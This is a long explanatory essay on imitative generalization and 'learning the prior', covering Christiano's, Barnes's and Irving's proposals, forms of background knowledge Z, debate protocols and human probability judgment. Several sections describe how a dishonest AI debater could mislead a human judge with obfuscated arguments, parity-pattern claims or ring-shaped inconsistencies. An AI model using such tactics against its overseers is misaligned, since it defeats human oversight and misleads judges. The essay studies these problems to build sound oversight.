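The difference between the single best Z and a full posterior grows with the size of Z. Suppose Z covers 1,000 independent claims, each with a posterior probability of 90%. The single best Z asserts all 1,000, though about 100 are false, while a full posterior would give each claim a 90% probability. In Strzalecki's formula, adding one term, a sufficiently heavy penalty for uncertainty, moves the best q from the posterior to the single best hypothesis.

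For some versions of Z, asking how plausible Z is gives the right number. Take a person who initially thinks R0 is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. For them, the chance that it lies between 2 and 3 is one in ten, whose logarithm is −2.3. The divergence between "uniform between 0 and 10" and "uniform between 2 and 3" has the same size, 2.3. The two match in size whenever Z only rules out possibilities and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. The question doesn't work for a statement like "the vaccine has a 70% chance of working". Moving from 50% to 70% has a divergence of 0.08, but nobody could get that number by asking how probable the statement is, because it expresses a degree of belief and isn't true or false.

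A second gap is in how people answer questions when Z is uncertain. Christiano expected P(y | x, Z) to reflect the uncertainty in Z, so a person would average the hypotheses' predictions and then state a probability. The theorem instead requires taking the log probability under each hypothesis first and then averaging. Suppose a coin lands heads 80% of the time under one hypothesis and 20% under another, the two are equally probable at first, and 100 tosses produce 60 heads. Bayes's rule favours the 80% hypothesis by about a trillion to one. If people average the predictions first, the highest-scoring Z gives that hypothesis a probability of only about two-thirds, because the average is then 60% heads. This forecasts these tosses better, but it isn't the Bayesian posterior. The two methods give similar results when one of the hypotheses is right.

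### The husky example in numbers

In Barnes's example, all the huskies in D are on snow and some of those in D* are on grass. An ordinary network trained on D may learn to label a picture a husky if its lower half has many white pixels. The scheme is meant to use people's prior to rule this out, and how well that works depends on the amount of data.

Rule A describes a husky as a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog. Its log prior is −20, which is low even though the rule is sensible, because before seeing any labels people would find many other descriptions about as likely. Labellers who use rule A give the right label a probability of 0.95, since a few other breeds also look like wolves. Rule B defines a husky as a picture with white pixels at the bottom. People find this absurd, so its log prior is −60. But snow is easy to spot, and labellers who use rule B give the right label a probability of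 0.99. Each photo adds log 0.95, or −0.0513, to rule A's score and log 0.99, or −0.0101, to rule B's.

| Photos in D | Score of rule A | Score of rule B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20.0 | −60.0 |
| 100 | −25.1 | −61.0 |
| 1,000 | −71.3 | −70.1 |
| 10,000 | −532.9 | −160.5 |

With 100 photos, rule A is far ahead of rule B. Its lead shrinks by about 0.041 with every photo and disappears at about 970 photos. With 1,000 photos, the search returns rule B, labellers who follow it fail to recognize the huskies on grass, and the third model learns to make the same mistakes.

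The human prior therefore gives a bad rule a fixed handicap. If the bad rule fits the data no better than a good one, the prior keeps the good rule ahead however many examples there are. If the bad rule fits slightly better, the good rule stays ahead only until the number of examples reaches the gap in log prior divided by the average gain in log likelihood per example. Treating Z as a full posterior changes little. At 1,000 photos, rule A would still have a probability of about 22%, and labellers could hedge, but by 1,100 its probability would be down to about half a percent.

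Shifting the balance between prior and data only changes how many photos it takes for rule B to win. If the comparisons had doubled every log prior, rule B would win after about 1,940 photos, and if they had halved every log prior, after about 485. Statisticians who distrust their model sometimes give the evidence less weight than Bayes's rule does, an approach Strzalecki discusses. Halving the weight of D also raises the number to about 1,940. A prior could keep rule B from ever winning if the total weight of the evidence stopped growing with more data, but then more data would stop helping good rules too.

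A better remedy is a good rule that predicts as well as the bad one. Suppose rule C describes the wolf-like dog and adds that whoever took the photos in D photographed their huskies on snow. This is an ordinary coincidence, so rule C's log prior might be −30, and labellers who know about it could give the right label a probability of 0.99. Rule C overtakes rule A after about 240 photos and always stays ahead of rule B, because B and C gain equally from each photo and C's log prior is 30 higher. Labellers can also see that the remark about snow is about the photos in D, and ignore it when they label D*.

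Rule C works because the missing knowledge fits in a sentence, but much of what people and networks know does not. Barnes warned that explaining how to recognize dog breeds is probably much harder than teaching someone with examples, and that looking for features people can name may not compete with unconscious pattern recognition. She suggested adding diagrams to Z. Christiano expected a similar shortfall in forecasting, where people with a few pages of notes would do worse than someone who had spent years practising on D. Any such shortfall causes a small loss in the objective on every example, and these losses add up as rule A's do.

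Barnes described a more troubling rival to Filan: an instruction to copy the output of a big neural network that does very well on D. People who follow it on D* are relying on the network's generalization again. Suppose people find this instruction so unacceptable that they give it a log prior of −200, and that copying the network gives the right label a probability of 0.999. It would still score higher than rule C after about 18,800 photos, and D may have billions. Barnes hoped that if people can extract any structure from the network and understand it, a Z that explains the structure will score higher than one that only tells people to trust the network. For that to happen, the explanation must predict almost exactly as well as the network. If its log prior is 170 higher and D has a billion examples, its log probability per example can be lower by less than two ten-millionths on average.

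## How could background knowledge too large to read be written down, searched and used?

To predict almost exactly as well as the network it competes with, a written explanation Z must contain nearly everything useful that the network could learn from D. Barnes also required that people be able to understand Z and that a computer be able to search for it easily. Barnes and Christiano considered several forms for Z, from a few pages of text to an entire neural network, and each falls short of at least one of these three requirements.

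### A few pages of text

The simplest Z is a document that one person can read in full and judge directly. It is hard to search for because text can only be edited in discrete steps. A network's weights are numbers, so a computer can calculate which tiny changes to them would improve the score fastest, but no such calculation gives the best next edit to a paragraph.

Christiano and Barnes both suggested training a model to search for Z by imitating people. Labellers could write their own guesses about what each breed looks like, or edit the current Z to make it more plausible or a better fit to D. The model could then propose far more edits than people have time to write.

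Language models have made this kind of search practical for short texts. In summer 2025, Biddulph and colleagues used a method called GEPA for their paper *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*. One language model answers questions by following written instructions, and another uses the answers and their scores to propose better instructions. The method repeats this many times and keeps the instructions that score best. In two of their three tasks, no instructions scored as well as reinforcement learning, which raises scores by adjusting a model's weights, perhaps because some strategies are hard to put into words. Showing the second model some answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning closed part of the gap. The search had no equivalent of Prior(Z), so the results are only evidence about how much of what training puts into weights can also be written as readable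 text.

Even a perfect search couldn't fit much knowledge into a few pages. Barnes thought that writing down everything a vision model knows about images would take an extremely long text. Diagrams might help a person use instructions about dogs, but it was much less clear to her how to help someone use instructions about protein folding. She told Filan that it would be "horribly inefficient" to write out as text what AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, has learned.

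### A library consulted through debate

Christiano avoided the length limit by letting Z become too long for anyone to read in full. Two models debate what to predict about x, assuming that everything in Z is true, and each quotes short passages that support its answer. The judge reads those passages and may understand almost nothing else in Z. Barnes described also using debate to estimate Prior(Z), where one debater can point to a passage and argue that it is unreasonable and should lower the estimate. Whether such judgments can be combined into a probability for all of Z is a separate problem.

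*Notes on Learning the Prior* compares this to people spending a few hours on Wikipedia to answer each question. A network that learned to imitate those answers would know more than any person, but people would still have decided how to use the information. The *Notes* calls the example a bit silly, because it's hard to see how to train a network to give the same answers without access to Wikipedia.

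The usefulness of a library this large depends on how reliable the debates about it are. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano reported on tests with human debaters and judges, many of which used physics problems. They found that a dishonest debater can often build a long argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step is at fault, so the honest one can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated argument problem.

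Suppose an argument has a million steps and ten of them are wrong. A judge who checks 1,000 steps at random has about a 1% chance of finding a mistake, so passing the check is little evidence that the argument is correct. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people may be able to trust an argument only if it is small compared with the computation used in training, or robust enough that a few mistakes don't matter. This limits the library form, because a prediction needs a long argument if it draws on thousands of passages that each affect how to read the others.

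### Text that a model produces on request

Z might also be too long to store. Christiano expected that complex beliefs could need a text many orders of magnitude larger than f. He proposed representing Z with another model, Mz, that produces any part of it on request. In the simplest version, Mz receives a number i and outputs the ith word of Z.

Christiano thought that plain text of this kind probably wouldn't work, because it would be too hard for Mz to produce. To generate word number 400 billion, for example, Mz would have to determine which sentence the word belongs to and what that sentence is about, without having generated any of the earlier text.

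He preferred to arrange Z as a tree. A complicated object at the top refers to slightly simpler objects, those refer to simpler ones, and so on down to objects short enough for a person to read. Mz then has to unpack only one step at a time. If each object unpacks into 1,000 simpler ones, there are a trillion pieces four steps down. At five seconds each, one person would need about 160,000 years to read them all, but could get from the top to any particular piece in four steps.

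People can supervise the compact objects in the upper levels without understanding them. One network compresses 1,000 pieces into a single code, and another expands the code. A person, helped by the models trained so far, judges whether the expanded version is close enough to the original. Each level loses some detail. Christiano said it was completely unclear whether the idea was realistic.

The tree also depends on knowledge breaking down into simpler parts. Barnes and Christiano observed that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer even when they couldn't write out an argument in a reasonable time that a layperson could check at every step. Experts use concepts that shorten their reasoning, and they may trust those concepts because of experience they can't turn into an argument.

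Mz might also generalize badly. Questions in D* could call for parts of Z that no question in D had used, and those parts could contain anything. Christiano answered that the estimate of Prior(Z) should cover them. The model that makes this estimate can look up any word of Z, and it is trained to find passages that make Z more complicated without improving predictions on D. Any passage that matters for D* should therefore already have come up somewhere in the tree of arguments about Z.

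### Searching over a compact code

Mz makes Z possible to store but harder to search for, because the model f has to work out what Z implies about each question and can't practically take an entire network as its input. Christiano's solution was to train a single Mz with a second input, a short list of numbers called z. Each z makes Mz produce a different version of Z, much as an image generator turns different lists of random numbers into different pictures. Mz learns to do this by imitating the versions of Z that people produce when they explore the possibilities with the help of amplification.

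The search then maximizes the same objective as before, with z in place of Z. Because z is a list of numbers, a computer can adjust it in small steps, as it does with a network's weights. Mz produces the relevant part of the library whenever the models need it. The search ends with z*, which a person can't interpret, and the readable Z* is whatever Mz produces from it.

Christiano hoped that, with this form, imitating people's exploration would be easy compared with the rest of the training, and that searching among codes would be easier than the corresponding search among networks. He found both quite plausible, but described training Mz through amplification as an open problem in its own right.

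The length of z limits how much the search can learn. Mz learns from people who haven't absorbed D, so anything learned from D has to be in z. If z has 1,000 numbers of 16 bits each, it holds 16,000 bits, enough to specify the answers to about 4,800 unrelated questions that each had ten equally plausible answers beforehand. If D contains the answers to a million such questions, z has to be more than 200 times longer to hold them. A z that holds everything a large network could learn from D can't be much smaller than the useful information in that network's weights.

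### Can D be distilled into a small core?

A commenter on Christiano's essay, jon_crescent, used the term "distilled core assumption" for the idea that a much smaller Z can hold the key information in D. For example, if D records the movements of the planets, Z might be the laws of physics. If the assumption holds, people can work with Z directly and networks only have to imitate them. If it doesn't, people need amplification or debate models to use Z, and the commenter asked whether this meant relying on how networks generalize again.

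Christiano thought the assumption was right, because a network's weights are already a distilled version of D and Z only has to compete with those weights. He therefore expected Z* to be about the same size as the network, which is small compared with D but still too large for a person to read. At one weight per second, a person would need about 32 years to look at every weight in a billion-weight network.

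His main reservation was that finding such a Z seemed really hard, and might just be the original problem in another form. People would have to be able to use Z to reason about D*, but a competitive Z would probably look "quite a lot like the weights of a neural network".

When Christiano wrote the essay, he imagined a Z* much bigger than a neural network, which a network such as Mz would represent in compressed form. About a year later he had moved away from this view, partly because of the obfuscated argument problem. He now thought that Z* would have to reflect the structure of the unaligned network, meaning the one that ordinary training on D would produce. A separate model that outputs all the knowledge in that network would not be enough. For now, he was considering only the case where people have plenty of time to study a Z as large as the network's weights. He expected it to be straightforward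 to extend this to people with limited time, but the extension would need something like amplification or debate, and so would have to deal with long arguments again.

Geoffrey Irving had come to a similar view by January 2021. In *Learning the smooth prior*, Irving wrote that nobody believes a wall of text is the right form for Z. It should instead be a network that generates statements, preferably with probabilities, and people should be able to ask it what it means by "husky" or "fluffy". Irving thought Z would probably end up being the network's own weights, in which case no statement would exist until somebody asked for it. Irving also doubted Christiano's hope that debate or amplification could reproduce the structure of the network's knowledge exactly. A practical system would need some way to stop and admit uncertainty when it can't resolve a question, in the hope that it could still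 resolve many others.

### A neural network with written annotations

Barnes had proposed making Z a neural network plus notes on what its parts do. One note might be that neuron 327 indicates dog ears, and another that the final neuron indicates whether the dog is a husky. Labellers assume the notes are correct, run the network on a photo and use what they see to judge the label. Separately, they judge how plausible the weights and notes are together. The search adjusts both to raise the total score. It can start from a network already trained on D, since that network will contain many useful features of dogs.

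An annotated network can hold knowledge that nobody can put into words. Barnes imagined a blind person labelling the photos. With only text, this person would have to go through each image pixel by pixel, following written instructions for calculating where the edges are. With an annotated network, the person only has to know that the parts for floppy ears and a fluffy coat are active, and doesn't need to understand the calculations underneath.

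The difficulty is making sure the notes are true. Some false notes would cause labelling errors on D. If a circuit (a group of connected neurons that does one job) responds to boats but its note says "pointy ears", labellers who trust the note will mislabel many dogs. But if a circuit responds to snow and its note says "husky", labellers who trust the note will do as well on D as they would with a real husky detector, because every husky in D is on snow.

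Prior(Z) is meant to expose the mistake, because people judging the prior can look at how the parts of the network connect. If a snow detector can activate the husky detector without ears, a tail or a coat, they will find that Z implausible and give it a low prior. A version whose husky detector depends on the ears, tail and coat fits D equally well and has a higher prior, so the search should select it. Labellers could also check which parts of the network are active on images in D*. For a husky on grass, they could see that the detectors for a fluffy coat, pointy ears, tail and paws were active, and draw their own conclusion.

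The check works only if people examine enough of the network. Suppose the note on the snow circuit says "fluffy coat" instead. The husky detector now seems to depend on a fluffy coat, as people would expect. To find the error, they would have to look at what feeds into the "fluffy coat" circuit and notice that it responds to white areas at the bottom of the picture, whatever their texture. The notes one level down could be wrong in the same way, so in the worst case people would have to check every level down to the pixels. Barnes left open what kind of notes and weights would let a person understand a computation well enough to use all of its knowledge, or to judge whether it is plausible. A search that rewards plausible notes might also find false ones that sound right.

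### Microscope AI

The annotated network is similar to microscope AI, a proposal by Chris Olah, who studies the insides of neural networks. People would train a network, use interpretability tools (methods for working out what a network's parts represent) to find out what it had learned, and then apply that knowledge themselves without deploying the network. Barnes thought this would be safer because nobody has to deploy anything resembling an agent, and people can inspect what the network learned before they rely on it. Inspection would keep them from unknowingly using a concept that generalizes badly, or a part of the network that is itself an optimizer with its own aims.

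Microscope AI trains a network first and then extracts something people can understand, while imitative generalization searches directly among things people can understand. Imitative generalization also tests whether an interpretation is correct by checking how well people who rely on it predict D. But it ends by deploying a network that imitates people, so it loses Microscope AI's benefit of not deploying a network. The deployed network can answer far more questions than people could answer themselves.

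*Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests that if Z turns out to be the weights, imitative generalization may reduce to a version of microscope AI. Both proposals depend on whether everything a given network knows can be put in a form people can understand. Barnes's example of what such a form might look like was the OpenAI Microscope, a collection of pictures showing what the neurons and layers of several image networks respond to. Its makers learned a lot about recognizing dog breeds from using it. Barnes thought it was hard to say whether such tools let a person use everything a network knows. Image networks are also a favourable case, because people can recognize fur and ears.

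### What does Z add to debate?

If people need debate or amplification to use a large Z, they may not need Z at all. A commenter on Barnes's post pointed out that a debate system could be trained directly on the questions in D*, with the debaters and judges free to search D. Z might then make the system more competitive but no safer. jon_crescent had asked Christiano a similar question about amplification, and Christiano replied that the system would still have to decide what to do with D. It would need to learn at least as much from D as ordinary training does, without introducing new alignment problems, and his essay had left open how amplification would do this.

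Barnes answered that the line between capability and safety isn't clear here, because designers can usually trade one for the other. When a model knows something only because it learned from a large dataset, the designers of a debate system without Z have three options. They can have the system go back through the dataset every time, which is very slow. They can refuse to trust the answer, which makes the system less useful. Or they can hope the answer is correct, which leaves the safety problem the scheme was supposed to solve.

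She also thought that Z would let debate solve more problems with any reasonable amount of computation. Without Z, a debate would need to contain a branch as large as the whole training dataset at arbitrary points. The judge wouldn't have to read the branch, because the debaters could narrow their disagreement to a small part of it. For example, to defend the claim that energy conservation works better than adding up forces, a debater could say how often it worked in each half of the data, let the opponent challenge one half, and then split that half again. With a billion examples, it takes about 30 rounds to reach a single example. But the debaters can give reliable figures for each half only if they have gone through the examples with this claim in mind.

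If a million questions in D* each depend on a different claim of this kind, the debaters must examine a billion examples for each, or a quadrillion in total. A search that tries 1,000 versions of Z on a billion examples makes a trillion judgments, a thousandth as many, and makes them only once. The difference grows when claims depend on one another. If interpreting each example requires a second lesson from the data, checking a single claim can take a billion times a billion steps. This is why Barnes regarded the gain as more than a convenience. The comparison assumes that a good Z exists and that the search can find it in a reasonable number of tries, and neither is known.

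Irving at first suspected that the best version of the scheme would turn out to be debate with cross-examination, but came to think that the scheme adds a check for consistency between debates. Irving used an example from the economist Tyler Cowen, in which government stimulus makes sense only if supply responds strongly to prices, and a higher minimum wage makes sense only if it doesn't. A model might recommend stimulus to one person and a higher minimum wage to another. If both subjects came up in one debate, cross-examination about supply could expose the contradiction, but in separate debates nobody would notice it. Irving's intuition was that the scheme would provide a way to search across possible conversations for conflicts like this.

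Evan Hubinger, who published Irving's notes with comments, suggested that debate itself could catch some of these conflicts if a debater were allowed to point out that its opponent, before seeing the current question, would have given a conflicting answer to a different one. Hubinger compared this to market making, a related scheme in which a model acting as a trader can show a person the probabilities that a market gives on other questions. Market making cannot correct an inconsistency that is too widely spread to show to a person, and Hubinger considered this the same kind of problem that Irving had raised.

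## Can people judge how probable a very large body of claims is?

Judging how probable the background knowledge Z is is much harder than using Z to predict an answer, and the scheme needs people to do both. To predict an answer, a person needs only the parts of Z that bear on the question. Someone labelling a photo of a husky can look up wolf-like dogs and ignore the entries on terriers. But Prior(Z) is the probability that everything in Z is true, so it depends on every claim. *Notes on Learning the Prior* therefore treats the prior as the bigger problem. People can judge a statement that combines a handful of claims, and any debate or model that helps them with a library-sized Z must still eventually give them statements of that size to judge.

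Christiano expected this to make debate and amplification only slightly harder. Both methods already had to weigh hypotheses sensibly to answer questions correctly, so he didn't think needing a good prior added much difficulty, though he called it a particularly challenging case. Irving was less sure in *Learning the smooth prior*. Hubinger, commenting on it, agreed that dealing with all of Z is a serious obstacle for any version of the scheme.

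### Many claims that must all be true

If claims are independent, the probability that all of them are true is the product of their separate probabilities. For 1,000 claims, the product is about 0.37 if each has a probability of 0.999, and about 0.00004 if each has a probability of 0.99.

Every detailed version of Z is improbable, which isn't a problem in itself because the search compares versions of Z with each other. But the result depends heavily on distinctions that people can't make reliably. Few people can tell whether they are 99% or 99.9% sure that a description of a dog breed is right. Over 1,000 claims, that difference changes the log prior by 9, and over a million claims by about 9,000. In the husky example, only a gap of 40 kept the rule about white pixels from winning straight away.

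One claim that is certainly false makes the product zero, however probable the other claims are. This could happen by accident. *Notes on Learning the Prior* cites an experiment by Bowman and colleagues, who trained a network to move gradually from one sentence to another. Between two unrelated sentences, it produced "i can't do it" and then "i can do it". A Z that asserts both has a prior of zero. Attaching probabilities to the statements, as Irving wanted, would avoid this, but people would then have to judge degrees of belief.

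The claims also may not be independent. Suppose again that each of 1,000 claims has a probability of 0.999. If they are either all true or all false, the probability that all are true is 0.999. If they are independent, it is 0.37. If exactly one is false and each is equally likely to be the false one, it is 0. Someone could therefore judge each claim's probability perfectly and still not know the probability that all are true.

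### From huskies to ripe tomatoes

Irving's main example is meant to show why sorting the claims into groups fails as a remedy. Claims in the same group would be closely related and claims in different groups would be independent, so people could judge the probability of each group as a unit and multiply the results.

The list begins with "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf." The second sentence says that a husky is very similar to a wolf, the third replaces "large" with "big", and the fourth says that huskies are closely related to wolves. After many more small changes, the list ends with "Tomatoes are usually red." Irving supposes that each sentence has a probability of about 0.9. The first four say nearly the same thing, so the probability that all four are true is also about 0.9. Adding the tomato sentence, which is almost unrelated to them, lowers this to about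 0.8.

The sentences in between are plausible because neural networks typically represent sentences as points in a continuous space, where any two points can be joined by small steps. Bowman and colleagues moved between sentences this way and found that the intermediate ones were almost always grammatical. Neighbouring sentences in such a chain make almost the same claim, so there is no good place to divide huskies from tomatoes.

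Dividing the chain anyway can produce a large error. Suppose it has 1,000 sentences, each with a probability of 0.9, and that whenever one sentence is true, the next is true with probability 0.999. The probability that all are true is then about 0.33. Cutting the chain into ten equal groups and multiplying their probabilities gives about 0.13. Using a hundred groups gives about 0.00001, and treating every sentence as independent gives about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶.

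A debater could exploit this deliberately. Irving compared it to lying with statistics, where someone picks statements that seem independent but aren't, to argue that the whole set is much less probable than it is. Fifty paraphrases of one claim with a probability of 0.9 would appear to have a joint probability of 0.005 if treated as independent.

### A few claims at a time

People form overall judgments of long books. Irving thought they do this by arguing from a few statements at a time, with connections simple enough to think through. This suggested what Irving called the n-way assumption, that P(Z) can be computed from the probabilities of sets of n claims, for some fairly small fixed n. Irving presented it as a vague hope and didn't say how to do the computation.

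The chain in the last example satisfies the assumption with n = 2 if each sentence depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. Multiplying the first sentence's probability by the probability of each later sentence given its predecessor gives exactly 0.33, using only the probabilities of single sentences and neighbouring pairs. But the assumption can't be true in general. *Notes on Learning the Prior* gives a counterexample with a four-sided die, and a small change to it makes the single probabilities match too, not just the pair probabilities.

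| Events | Each event | Each pair together | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The roll is in {1,2}; in {1,3}; in {1,4} | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| The roll is in {1,2}; in {1,3}; in {2,3} | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |

In the top row, a roll of 1 makes all three events happen. In the bottom row, no number belongs to all three sets.

Suppose three claims in Z are related like the events in the bottom row. A dishonest debater who wants a high prior can correctly tell the judge that each claim has an even chance of being true and that each pair is true together a quarter of the time. The debater can then falsely conclude that all three could well be true together. A judge who checks only single claims and pairs will find no mistake.

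With three claims, an honest debater can ask about all three at once, but the same trick works with many more. The number of events that happen is always odd in the top row and always even in the bottom row, and 21 claims can follow the same pattern. Any 20 of them then behave like 20 independent coin tosses, whether the number of true claims is always odd or always even. Yet all 21 are true about one time in a million in the odd case and never in the even case. The honest debater could still win by pointing out that the number of true claims is always even, but only after noticing this and if the judge could be convinced. *Notes on Learning the Prior* poses the research problem of classifying the patterns that break the n-way assumption, then either keeping debaters from using them or showing that every such argument has a fairly simple rebuttal.

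### A debate about P(Z)

Shah didn't see why ordinary debate couldn't estimate the prior, and sketched how it might go. One debater says P(Z) is 10⁻³⁰, because the first half of Z has probability 10⁻¹³ and the second half, given the first, has probability 10⁻¹⁷. The other says the second figure should be 10⁻¹¹, which makes the total 10⁻²⁴. They keep splitting the disputed part in half until they disagree about a single sentence. One of them then argues that "a husky is a type of dog" has a probability of 0.99 given the rest of Z, since it has a probability of 0.99 alone and nothing else in Z materially changes this.

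Irving replied that this protocol seems to rely on the n-way assumption with n = 2, because the debaters do all the splitting and the person judges only one or two statements at the end. Shah answered that the last step would need more debate, in which the debaters could quote from the rest of Z as they would from any large reference work. Shah asked whether ordinary debate would be impossible too if that was impossible. Irving didn't think so, because people may be able to judge debates about some questions and not about others. Neither knew what the transcripts would look like.

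The weak point is the claim that nothing else in Z matters. The opponent can quote a single passage that contradicts the sentence, but may have no passage to quote if the sentence depends on a pattern across thousands of claims, as in the odd and even cases.

Irving described another way to cheat, using statements arranged in a ring so long that any one debate covers only part of it. A debater could claim that whichever part is being debated is highly probable, although the probabilities around the whole ring would then add up to far more than one. For example, Z might have to spread its belief over 1,000 rival estimates of some quantity, and a debater might defend a probability of 1% for each in separate debates. No single figure looks wrong, but the total is 1,000%. A system that sampled 50 of the estimates at random could detect this. Irving thought this kind of sampling was something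 the scheme might add to debate, if anyone could work out the details.

Shah also asked what would happen as models became more capable. If the n-way assumption is only approximately true, a clever enough debater should eventually find an argument that exploits the error. Shah saw three possible answers: such arguments might not exist or designers might be able to block them, a slightly wrong prior might not matter, or designers could raise n as the models improved. Irving favoured a weaker form of the first, or else the conclusion that the scheme might not work. Irving compared the problem to computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. For some calculations there is a proven limit on the effect of rounding, so even a very intelligent adversary cannot find an input that exceeds it. Designers might similarly leave enough margin to cover the failures of the n-way assumption. The analogy depends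 on such a limit, and nobody has one yet for claims about the world. In the die example, the log prior is −1.4 in one case and minus infinity in the other, which is an infinite difference.

In a comment on the *Notes*, Irving saw no way to avoid some simplifying assumption. If part of what a model has learned is statistical, people can understand it only in simplified form. Designers would then have to show that the gap between the simplified form and what the model has learned is smaller than their safety margins, or find a way to make the model act only on what people can interpret.

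### What small groups of claims determine

Mathematicians have studied a version of this question since 1854, when George Boole asked what the probabilities of some combinations of events imply about the probability that at least one of the events happens. If each event is that a particular claim in Z is false, then P(Z) is one minus the probability that at least one of them happens.

The simplest lower bound on P(Z) is 1 minus the sum of the probabilities that each claim is false. For 1,000 claims at 0.999, that sum is 1, so the bound is 0 and gives no information. Better bounds also use the probabilities of pairs of claims, but Kaski, Mannila and Mohapatra (2026) proved in *Optimal Union Probability Interval Is NP-Hard* that finding the best possible bounds from single and pairwise probabilities is NP-hard, so there is almost certainly no efficient method that always works. Earlier researchers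 had shown that it is also NP-hard to decide whether a list of such probabilities is consistent. A debater could therefore cite probabilities that no set of claims could have, and there may be no practical way to detect this. These results are about the worst case, and a particular Z might be much easier.

Judging claims in larger groups helps, but not enough. *Computing the probability of intersection* (Barvinok, 2025) describes a result by Linial and Nisan that makes no assumption about how events depend on one another. Estimating the probability that at least one of n events happens requires the probabilities of combinations of about √n events. For a Z with a million claims, people would have to judge about 1,000 claims at a time. Even then, Barvinok warns, the estimated probability that none of the events happens can be badly wrong if the true probability is tiny. P(Z) is such a probability,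 and the objective uses its logarithm, so mistaking 10⁻³⁰ for 10⁻²⁴ makes a great difference.

Barvinok's own theorem gives a more encouraging result for claims that are each very unlikely to be false and share their sources of uncertainty with only a few others. The probabilities of small groups of these claims determine P(Z) to any chosen relative accuracy, and the group size needed grows with the logarithm of the number of claims. Something like the n-way assumption therefore holds in this case, with an n that grows slowly. But if each claim depends on two sources of uncertainty and shares them with at most five other claims, the theorem requires each to have less than about one chance in 11 million of being false. Barvinok doubts that this limit is the best possible. The requirement that each claim share its sources of uncertainty with only a few others is a greater obstacle for Z, because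 the sentences between huskies and tomatoes are each closely related to a very large number of others.

### Debates in which the claims have probabilities

Irving later worked with Brown-Cohen and others on *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), which describes a form of debate that uses probabilities explicitly. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, assigns a joint probability distribution to them, covering every combination of true and false. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. In the last round, a person's judgment determines who was closer.

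This helps with obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that a step is wrong but not which one. Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, one of them false. The estimator gives each subclaim a 10% chance of being false, without needing to find the false one. Whichever one the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1 and the prover gains little.

The method has two limits that matter for Prior(Z). The joint distribution has an entry for every combination of answers, and the estimator's computation budget in the proof grows roughly as 2³ᵍ, where g is the number of subclaims. That factor is about a billion for ten subclaims and a billion billion for twenty. The method therefore handles joint probabilities only for small groups of subclaims and relies on splitting the problem repeatedly to cover the rest.

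The other limit is a condition called stability. An honest prover is sure to do well only if small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims can't have a large effect on the main claim. (An earlier version of the paper defined this condition wrongly, and three of its authors corrected the error.) A claim that 1,000 things are all true is about as unstable as a claim can be. Even if all of them are true, a dishonest estimator can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. The main claim would then be certainly false, yet the estimator is wrong by only 0.001 about any single subclaim. The protocol rejects such arguments even when they are correct. This is safer than accepting false ones, but it means that nobody can use the protocol to establish that everything in Z is correct.

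Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, measured this instability and showed how it weakens debate. In their protocol, one debater splits a claim into parts and says which are true. The other either shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, which wins the debate, or picks a part at random to examine. Suppose the first debater says that two-thirds of the papers on some subject support a conclusion, when at most half do. At least a quarter of the papers said to support it must then be misdescribed, so a random check of those papers has at least a one-in-four chance of finding an error. This argument has a sensitivity of 4. A claim that n things are all true has a sensitivity of n, because one false part makes the whole claim false, and a random check finds that part only one time in n.

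If an argument splits in this way at each of d levels, the number of checks needed is about the sensitivity raised to the power d. With 99 parts at each of three levels, requiring a two-thirds majority at every step takes on the order of 64 checks, while requiring every part to be true takes on the order of 970,000, as many as checking every part. Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use a person's judgment only by asking questions and getting answers. Their proof lets the answers to different questions vary freely, so closely related claims, like Irving's paraphrases, might need fewer checks, but only if the judge can rely on their being related.

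The scheme strictly requires only an estimate of log Prior(Z), not a judgment that everything in Z is true, so people could ask whether log Prior(Z) is above, say, −30. That turns a conjunction into a sum, which is less sensitive to small errors as long as they don't all go the same way. But one claim that is certainly false still makes the sum minus infinity, and that claim is as hard to find as before.

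### How good are people's priors?

A commenter on Barnes's post objected that people are really bad at assigning priors even to fairly simple statements, and that this is the main reason they need science. The commenter also had no idea, even in theory, how to assign a prior to a combination of many big claims that might interact in arbitrarily complicated ways.

Barnes agreed that people aren't great at this, but replied that nobody has a better prior than the best one a person can form with AI assistance. If that person came to think a neural network's prior was better, they could adopt it. Another reply was that science mostly improves the evidence and leaves the prior in place. Infinitely many theories fit any set of results, and scientists still choose among them by preferring simple ones. These replies are good reasons to use human judgment, but they don't show that it is good enough.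 Data can't correct mistakes in that judgment when different versions of Z fit D equally well.

Psychologists have found that people make systematic mistakes when judging probabilities. According to *Beyond Calibration* (2026), when people assign probabilities to three or more options that cover every possibility, the total exceeds one, and they rate a possibility as more likely when someone spells out its parts. They also commit the conjunction fallacy, judging a detailed story more probable than one of its details. This is a serious problem for Prior(Z), because adding a claim can never make the whole more probable. If a plausible extra detail raises people's ratings, the prior will favor versions of Z with more such details.

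Models that help people, or imitate them, may not correct this. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked language models for the probabilities of related events in stock returns. They then computed the guaranteed profit from betting against the answers, which is zero if the probabilities are consistent. They found substantial inconsistency, which grew when the events had richer logical connections. Irrelevant details in the question could make it ten times larger. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven leading models and found that consistency varied about 4.5-fold and that persistent inconsistency was a sign of error. Betting against a model and looking for contradictions don't require knowing the right answers, so designers could use such tests on a model trained to estimate Prior(Z). But passing a test on pairs of claims would not be enough, because probabilities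 that are consistent for each pair may not fit any single distribution over all the claims (*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, 2026).

Barnes's reply about combinations of claims was that people never have to calculate the prior, only to compare versions of Z. This removes a large part of the difficulty. If Z and Z′ are identical except that one contains claim s and the other claim s′, then

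P(Z) / P(Z′) = P(s | the rest) / P(s′ | the rest),

because the probability of the rest cancels. Nobody has to multiply a million numbers or know whether a typical claim is 99% or 99.9% certain.

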